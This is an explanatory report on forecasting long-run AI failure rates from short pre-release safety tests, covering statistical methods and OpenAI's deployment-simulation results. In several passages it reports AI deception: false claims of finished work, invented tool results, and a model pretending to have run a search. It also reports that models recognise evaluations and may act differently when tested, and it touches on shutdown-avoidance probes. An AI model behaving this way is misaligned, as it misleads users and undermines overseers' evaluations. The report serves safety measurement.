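# Extrapolating pre-deployment AI safety evaluations to long-run failure rates

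## What does a short safety test measure?

Developers run safety evaluations before releasing a new AI model. They give the model a large set of inputs and count how often its responses show unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a crime or falsely reporting that work is finished. The testing takes days or weeks. People then use the model for months or years, while its uses, its users and the model itself change. In this report, extrapolation means using the test count to forecast how often the behaviour will occur over that whole period.

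Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 100,000 turns (a turn is one response by the model) and finds 10 failures. In the year after release, the chatbot produces 100 million turns and the developer updates it four times. Scaling up the test result in proportion gives an estimate of 10,000 failures for the year. This estimate holds only if the test estimated the failure rate accurately, the test inputs resembled what users ask, and nothing that affects the rate changed during the year.

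The numbers are realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model complied with requests about non-violent crime in 11.4 of every 100,000 turns, gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 and produced disallowed sexual content in 110.2. The data cover four successive models in under eight months, so four updates in a year is also realistic.

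### The rate and its denominator

The failure rate is the share of turns that show a defined unwanted behaviour. In the example, it is 10 per 100,000, or 0.01 percent. Williams and colleagues used another language model, with fixed written instructions, to grade which turns counted, and they used the same grader before and after release. A stricter grader would have found a higher rate in the same responses, so a developer who changes graders between the test and a later check can't compare the two results.

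The denominator needs as much care. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. Its model card reported responses worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card omits how many of those were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users.

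A developer measures a failure rate over an evaluation window, which is a specific period and set of inputs. The forecast covers the deployment lifetime, which is the whole time the system is in use, including later versions. Exposure, the number of turns in a given stretch of that lifetime, connects the two. It is a better measure of that lifetime than calendar time because a month with 20 million turns has twenty times as many opportunities for failure as a month with one million.

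### Sampling error

Another 100,000 turns from the same source, with the same model, might have produced 7 failures or 14. Statisticians usually treat a count of rare, independent events as a Poisson variable and ask which true averages are compatible with the count. For a 95 percent interval, the lower limit is the average at which 10 or more failures would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which 10 or fewer would. The course notes *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* give these limits as 4.80 and 18.39, along with a direct formula. For a count of *c*, the lower limit is half the 2.5th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2*c* degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5th percentile with 2(*c* + 1).

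The true rate in the example could thus plausibly be anywhere from 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000, which would mean 4,800 to 18,400 failures in the year, before accounting for any other source of error. Chance variation during the year adds little to this uncertainty. If the true rate were exactly 10 per 100,000, the number of failures over 100 million independent turns would almost always be within about 2 percent of 10,000.

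A test with no failures at all invites a worse mistake. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to fellow surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single complication. Their remedy was the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper 95 percent limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, for *n* above 30. The reasoning is short. With a failure probability *p* per turn, the chance of *n* clean turns in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*), and this drops to 5 percent when *np* reaches 3. Zero failures in 100,000 turns are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 per 100,000, and with 3,000 failures in the year. (The rule puts all 5 percent on one side. A two-sided interval, like the one for 10 failures, would have an upper limit of 3.69.)

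Those 3,000 failures are an upper limit, which makes a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in further calculations. For a single best guess, Williams and colleagues add half a failure to the count and one turn to the total, a standard correction called Jeffreys smoothing. For a test of 100,000 turns with no failures, that gives 0.5 per 100,000, or about 500 failures in the year. The upper limit is six times the best guess, so a forecaster has to be clear about which one they are giving.

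More testing narrows the range, as this illustration shows:

| Test result | 95% limits, per 100,000 turns | Failures in 100 million turns, if the rate holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100,000 | up to 3.0 (one-sided) | up to 3,000 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 4,800 to 18,400 |
| 100 in 1 million | 8.1 to 12.2 | 8,100 to 12,200 |
| 1,000 in 10 million | 9.4 to 10.6 | 9,400 to 10,600 |

All of these limits assume that turns are independent, but turns in a test set rarely are. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one of them tends to fail on the others. Kaur applies the usual correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With clusters of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 100,000 turns carry about as much information as 53,000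 independent ones.

### The test and the first day of use

The table does not show whether the test inputs resemble real ones. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) compares the problem with automated driving, where engineers evaluate a car for particular roads, weather and traffic, and need new evidence before they extend the conclusion to other conditions. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of inputs places no upper limit on the failure rate under a different distribution, unless the evaluator adds an assumption that links the two. All the failures might occur on requests that users make constantly but the test almost never includes.

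Failure rates in tests and in ordinary use can differ greatly. OpenAI tests its models on "challenging prompts" taken from past conversations in which its models misbehaved, so one would expect more failures on them than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses about violence on 16.9 percent of these prompts. In ordinary use, Williams and colleagues found violent content in 13.7 of 100,000 turns, a rate some 1,200 times lower. The same conversion factor does not work for non-violent wrongdoing, where the model had an unsafe rate of 0.0 percent on the challenging prompts but failed 11.4 times per 100,000 turns in ordinary use.

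A safety test's result depends on its format as well as its content. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of those from real use. Recognition doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but when it does, the measured rate describes how the model behaves when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites models' growing ability to recognise tests as a reason dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

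Developers can shrink this gap by testing on realistic inputs. In deployment simulation, they replay past user conversations and have the new model write the next response. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that these forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would give an estimate of 15 or 6.67 per 100,000.

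### Drift after release

A test that perfectly matched the first day of use could still misestimate the failure rate over the rest of the year because of drift. Drift is any change after the evaluation window that alters the failure rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that data from a beta test, a trial release to a limited group of users, can partly correct a mismatch between test and real inputs but cannot account for changes over time. The production figures from Williams and colleagues have the same limit because those for GPT-5.4 come from two weeks of traffic in March 2026.

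Drift has three main sources. One is distribution shift, a change in the mix of inputs or situations the system encounters. As a tax deadline approaches, more people ask a chatbot about their returns. If it invents figures more often in tax answers than in recipes, its overall rate of invented figures rises, even though it handles each kind of question as before. Williams and colleagues list seasons, world events and new third-party tools among the likely causes.

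User adaptation is a change in how people use a system because of what they have learned about it. For example, people who find the chatbot reliable for short letters start giving it whole contracts. Somebody else finds a wording that gets past a refusal and posts it on a forum.

A model update is a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its safety filters after the evaluation. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate at which the model misstated or invented the results of its tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 turns. Changes in traffic can explain little of that rise, because Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 198 when they ran the new model on conversations from the old model's period. Updates can also lower failure rates. Needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 17.6 per 100,000 turns between the same two versions, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports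 that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks.

Distinguishing these sources is useful because the same check will not detect them all. A developer who reruns the original test after an update may well see the update's effect, but will learn nothing about distribution shift or user adaptation, because the old inputs don't include users' new questions or habits.

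A test with a hundred times more turns narrows the estimate of the failure rate under test conditions, but it does not correct for harder questions or drift in real use. The test of 10 million turns in the last row of the table gives a range of 9.4 to 10.6 failures per 100,000 turns. Suppose the rate in real use is 15 on the first day, because users ask harder questions than the testers did, and drift raises the average over the year to 20. There would then be 20,000 failures over the year, nearly twice the top of the forecast range.

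### Rates, totals and single catastrophes

A rate per turn suits a comparison between two versions of a model, since it does not depend on how much people use either. To get the number of failures over a model's lifetime, the developer has to multiply the rate in each period by the number of turns in that period and add up the results, so the timing of drift matters. Suppose the rate is 10 per 100,000 turns for the first half of the year and 20 for the second, and 90 million of the year's 100 million turns fall in the second half because use is growing. The total is 1,000 + 18,000 = 19,000 failures. Applying the simple average of the two rates to all 100 million turns would give 15,000.

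For catastrophes, the chance of at least one matters more than the total, because one is already too many. Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the probability that at least one response among many shows the behaviour. If query *i* produces it with probability *p*ᵢ, this equals 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ), or one minus the chance that every response is clean. With a constant probability of one in 100 million per turn, 100 million turns carry a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. If drift doubles the probability per turn, the expected number of catastrophes doubles from one to two, but the chance of at least one rises only to 86 percent. A multiplier that is right for the expected number therefore cannot be applied to the chance of at least one, since doubling 63 percent would give an impossible 126 percent.

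Short tests are far too small for this purpose. To keep the chance of even one catastrophe in 100 million turns below 5 percent, the probability per turn must stay under about one in two billion. By the rule of three, a developer would need nearly six billion test turns without a catastrophe to show that directly, about sixty times the year's traffic. OpenAI does not expect even its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Researchers have to estimate the probability of much rarer behaviours indirectly, as Jones and colleagues do by extrapolating from the queries that come closest to producing a failure.

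## How far can a test result be extended if nothing changes?

In the easiest case, the developer does not change the model after release, and people keep asking the same kinds of question in the same proportions as in the test. For a behaviour that appeared 10 times in 100,000 turns, the forecast of 4,800 to 18,400 failures in the year then holds. It is harder to forecast behaviours that never appeared in the test but would do great harm if they appeared later. Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plant software decades before language models existed.

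### Predicting from a clean record

Suppose each turn fails with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. Before the test, the forecaster treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* clean turns is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Bayes' theorem uses this chance to reweight the values of *p* after a clean test, so values that would probably have caused a failure lose most of their weight. The forecaster then averages the chance of *m* more clean turns over the reweighted values:

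P(*m* more clean | *n* clean) = ∫(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The last step works because the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* from 0 to 1 is 1/(*k* + 1). After 100,000 clean turns, the chance that the next 100,000 will also be clean is almost exactly one half. For the next million it is 9 percent, and for the year's 100 million it is about 1 in 1,000. A clean test therefore supports predictions only about a stretch of use roughly as long as the test.

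Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for running time. After a period *t*₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further period *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The usual requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer with no other evidence would have to see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, before putting the chance of a billion more at 50%.

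Developers also have other evidence, such as a run of earlier products that caused no disaster. Littlewood and Strigini applied the formula to that evidence too, with *m* = 1. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, the expected chance that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten safe predecessors would give 92 percent, but only if the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody knew how to measure that resemblance for software. Littlewood and Strigini also asked how confident an observer must be before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer has to start out giving it a 46 percent chance, so the test adds four percentage points.

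Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion using classical statistics. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies of the system running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems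 in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

Time is less of an obstacle for a chatbot, because a developer can run many copies in parallel without waiting for real users. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 20-year retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible for conventional software too. But they pointed out that the uncertainty is then about the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was right. For a language model, the oracle is usually another model. If it misses half of all failures at random, 100,000 apparently clean turns provide only as much evidence as 50,000 turns checked without error. More turns won't reveal a kind of failure that the oracle always misses.

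### Conservative Bayesian inference

The choice of a uniform prior strongly affects the result. The half-failure correction used earlier for a best guess corresponds to another standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on very small values of *p*. With the same test data, the Jeffreys prior raises the chance of a clean year from 0.1 percent to about 3 percent.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, began a line of work that avoids choosing a full prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then derives the most pessimistic prediction compatible with them. Strigini (2025) gives a simple example in workshop slides. Someone is 90 percent sure that a system's failure probability is one in ten million, but allows a 10 percent chance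 that it is one in a hundred. The overall probability of failure is then about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the 10 percent doubt.

The version closest to the present problem comes from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. Their assessor commits to a single number, the probability *P* that the software has no relevant fault at all, and says nothing about how bad it is otherwise. They proved that the worst case puts all the remaining belief on one failure probability *q*, which gives

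P(*m* more clean | *n* clean) = [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n*+*m*)] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*]

The assessor then uses the value of *q* that makes this smallest. That value is low enough for the fault to have gone undetected in the test but high enough for it to show up later. If *q* were near 1, a few clean turns would have ruled the fault out, and if it were near 0, the fault would hardly matter.

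Applied to 100,000 clean turns, the different starting points give these chances of no failure, calculated here as an illustration:

| Further turns | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Worst case, *P* = 50% | Worst case, *P* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91% | 95% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 71% | 83% | 97% |
| 1 million | 9% | 30% | 60% | 93% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 3% | 50% | 90% |

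Over a further 100,000 turns, the test raises an initial belief of 50 percent to 83 percent. Over the year, it barely changes the assessor's initial beliefs, so the bottom row still shows 50 and 90 percent.

Such a belief seems hard to justify for a language model. Strigini and Povyakalo had in mind simple programs that engineers can inspect exhaustively or prove correct. They do allow for software that is only nearly fault-free, but its failure rate has to be extremely low. At one failure per billion turns, the chance of a year without failures is already down to 90 percent. A language model also picks its words partly at random, so it might still give an answer it has refused to give a thousand times.

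Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case chances of failure-free operation for whole collections of priors. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) covers tests that may not be independent, such as prompts that share a template.

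### Building confidence in stages

If a test supports predictions only for a period of use about as long as the test itself, a developer can release the system gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this might work for aircraft. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million by the time of the paper. At first, regulators need confidence only in the next six months, when few aircraft will be flying. The record of those months then supports a forecast for a larger fleet over the following six.

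Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this practice into a method for self-driving cars. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car is as safe as the average American driver takes 275 million miles without a death, which is out of reach before release. Even someone already 90 percent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than that would need 69 million miles. Bishop and colleagues instead calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further driving for which the risk of a mishap stays below a chosen limit. Each mile without a mishap extends the horizon, but a growing fleet reaches it sooner, so the manufacturer has to control the growth of the fleet as well as the quality of the car.

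For the chatbot, suppose the developer accepts a 10 percent risk of a failure at each stage. Under the uniform prior, 100,000 clean turns allow about 11,000 more. Under the worst-case formula with *P* = 50 percent, they allow about 46,000. With the uniform prior's smaller steps, the developer would need 66 stages to cover the year's 100 million turns, and the chance of passing all of them without a failure would still be 1 in 1,000. Stages don't change that chance, but they limit how many people are using the model when the first failure occurs. This is valuable if the developer can survive that failure and learn from it, but much less so if the first failure is the catastrophe.

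### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

All of these methods treat a turn as either a failure or a success, and so discard information. A refusal that the model would repeat in a million attempts and one that it would abandon in every fiftieth both count as clean. Jones and colleagues use the difference to forecast failures that have not yet happened. Their method has four steps:

1. For each query in the evaluation set, estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to that query shows the behaviour. The direct way is to sample many responses and count.
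2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, *S*, and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Extend the line. Setting *S* = 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* should exceed, ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

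The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel, log *S* is close to linear in the upper tail, so the risk can grow quickly with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. A developer who tested those 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures. But the exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with every further factor of ten. The riskiest query in 10,000 would therefore have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100, and the riskiest in 100,000 would have a probability of 1 in 10.

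Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments small enough to measure in full. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers then used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, most experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from the model, instead of the probability of any harmful answer.

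Across all settings, 72 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 percent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the fitted line. For safety, the rate of underestimates matters more than the average error, because a forecast that is too low may lead to an unsafe release.

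The method was much more accurate in a smaller experiment closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. The method also worked when the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives the model. But Jones and colleagues caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

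The forecast uses only ten points and depends on which queries happen to be in the evaluation set. When the researchers forecast how many queries would pass a given danger level, averaging over many random evaluation sets halved the error, but a developer normally has only one set. The longest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude, the same as going from 100,000 tested turns to 100 million. However, the simulated deployments drew on only 100,000 distinct queries per substance. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to millions or billions, but nobody has measured whether it does.

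### When the test set misses a rare kind of query

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, analysed where this forecast goes wrong. It found that the forecast inherently tends to over-predict, which is the safer direction, but that one condition can reverse this tendency, namely when the test set lacks a rare kind of input on which the model fails often. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the full argument in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, which splits the error into three parts.

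Part of the error is noise, which explains why the forecasts are usually too high. The method assumes that one query in 1,001 would reach the highest of 1,000 scores. The true rate might be one in 500 or one in 5,000, and its average on the plot's logarithmic scale is about one in 1,800. The line therefore makes high scores look more common than they are, and it usually climbs too fast. Consistent with this, Jones and colleagues found that about two-thirds of their forecasts were not underestimates.

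Another part of the error depends on whether the true tail is straight. If the scores rise faster than a line, the forecast will be too low, and if they level off, it will be too high. The last part appears only when the test set misses a whole kind of query. Suppose one request in a million uses an unusual trick that works half the time. A test of 100,000 turns has a 90 percent chance of containing no such request, while the year will contain about 100, of which about 50 will cause failures. The line describes the other requests well but gives no information about the trick.

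Schwarzer and Niekum built this situation into a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. The forecast was too low, as they intended. The more worrying result came from toxic prompts in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to predict the result for 2,050, about eight times as many. The forecast was some 60 times too low, even though the test and deployment prompts were drawn at random from the same pool.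 Developers therefore cannot count on the method's tendency to over-predict as a safety margin.

Common queries may contain no information about rare ones, so a better forecaster would not solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", measure how badly the first predicts the second, and train the model to reduce that error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. A model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply, which the score does not cover. To test for this, the researchers checked 8,064 longer responses from a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them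 and the trained version in none. They have not tried the method on models above 8 billion parameters, and the training requires deployment-sized sets of prompts.

### Measuring the risk of a single query

Forecasts of this kind need good elicitation probabilities, but estimating them by counting takes many samples when a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce that number. The method samples from an unsafe copy of the model, made by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. Each harmful answer is weighted by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's, so an answer that the copy is 1,000 times as likely to produce counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The average over all samples,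 with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure probability. The method matched brute-force counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The brute-force counts show that testing one response per query can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful response. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74 percent had produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models on this test, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. These results are direct evidence against assigning a high probability to such models having no faults.

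The wording of a request matters as much as sampling. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. Testing a question in one form may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will respond to the same question in another.

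Risk estimates for many queries make it easier to predict extreme risks among unseen ones. Researchers randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into an evaluation set (30 percent) and a deployment set (70 percent). They used the evaluation set to forecast the worst case in the deployment set, and the forecast closely matched the result. This was an easy test because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and nearly every request in it had close paraphrases in the evaluation set. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often lack. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason before they answer.

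### What each method loses when drift begins

The formula for a clean record holds only if the failure probability *p* stays constant. If *p* doubles after the test, each later turn carries as much risk as two tested turns, and the chance that the next 100,000 turns are all clean falls from one half to one third. A forecaster who knew the multiplier could put it into the formula, but a clean test gives no information about it. Butler and Finelli thought the problem hopeless even with a constant failure probability, and noted that testers would have to estimate a changing one separately for every point in time.

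Conservative Bayesian inference is weakened less when only the mix of requests changes. A program with no faults has none under any mix, so the belief *P* still holds as long as the range of possible requests and the required responses stay the same, but the clean turns lose some of their value as evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) illustrates how much value they might keep with an example from automated driving, where adverse conditions were rarer in the new setting than in the old. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting to 200 from the new one raised confidence in the safety target from 84 to 90 percent. That gain depends on having reason to think the new setting is no worse. A model update also removes the basis for *P*, because the belief was about a program no longer in use.

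Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens otherwise. They warn that adversaries may adapt to the model and that users may take it into new settings. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a mild shift in distribution in the password game, drawing the test prompts only from the gentlest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two distributions can be almost indistinguishable by standard measures while their extremes differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough. So checking that this month's traffic looks like last month's cannot guarantee that the worst-case forecast still holds.

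Each estimate by Angell and colleagues applies to one query and one model, so it stays correct when people change what they ask. But such a change alters how often each query occurs and introduces queries that nobody has measured. If the model is updated, every probability has to be estimated again, even if the queries stay the same.

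## How well have forecasts made before release matched rates seen afterwards?

The forecasts of rare failures described above were checked only against simulated deployments, with queries from the same pool as the test. In a harder check, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT, then counted how often each occurred in real conversations. Half of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of about 1.5 of the observed rate, but one was 21 times too low. Assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model would have been about as accurate overall.

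### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation starts from conversations that users had with the new model's predecessor. The researchers then take five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit over the responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
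4. Grade every response for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share that fails is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses. For deceptive behaviour, it also read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Replaying a single response cannot show how the conversation would have continued after the user reacted to the new model, but in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

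The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The results therefore describe ordinary text chat and may not hold for longer tasks in which a model works with files and tools.

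Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Another eight cover deception and evasion, such as presenting something as fact when the model's own reasoning indicates that it is false, or promising to keep working in the background when the model is doing nothing. The last category counts responses in which the model's reasoning mentions an evaluation.

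### The forecast for GPT-5.4

The researchers replayed GPT-5.2's conversations using GPT-5.4, and fixed their predictions before seeing results from real use. They then measured the real rates from 12 to 26 March 2026, days 7 to 21 after release. The table gives all rates per 100,000 turns. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller.

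| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× too low |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× too low |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× too low |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× too low |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× too low |
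| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× too low |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7× too low |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6× too low |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× too low |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× too high |
| False claims of background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5× too high |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× too high |
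| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× too high |
| Mentions of an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2× too high |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× too low |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2× too low |
| False claims of finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1× too high |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1× too high |
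| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts came within a factor of two. The other five were all too low, the more dangerous direction.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The rate was forecast to fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2. Over the example chatbot's 100 million turns, a developer would have expected 1,700 cases and seen 35,200. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

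The headline result is more favourable, with a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across the 20 categories and three releases. But two of the three sets of forecasts were retrospective, and some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the table give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

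### Comparison with simpler forecasts

The study's main hypothesis was that simulation would forecast failure rates better than assuming no change since the previous model. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed number of failures. If *K* of *N* responses failed and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*, and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test of the hypothesis gave a *p*-value of 0.66, so the data do not support it.

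A few common behaviours largely determine that average. The simulation's biggest gain over the old rates was on invented tool results, where it correctly forecast a threefold rise, but it lost about as much on fabricated facts. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored almost the same. The old rates also do well on the simpler measure in the table: their median error is again a factor of about 1.5, 13 of the 20 are within a factor of two, and their worst miss is a factor of 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

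Simulation did better in categories where behaviour changed. In 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulated rate was closer than the old rate to the one seen after release. This was true in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5.4 resembling GPT-5.2 in many respects, and to a bias in their simulation that mattered most where little else had changed. Their explanation is plausible. However, a developer does not know before release which categories will change, and so cannot use the simulation only where it works best.

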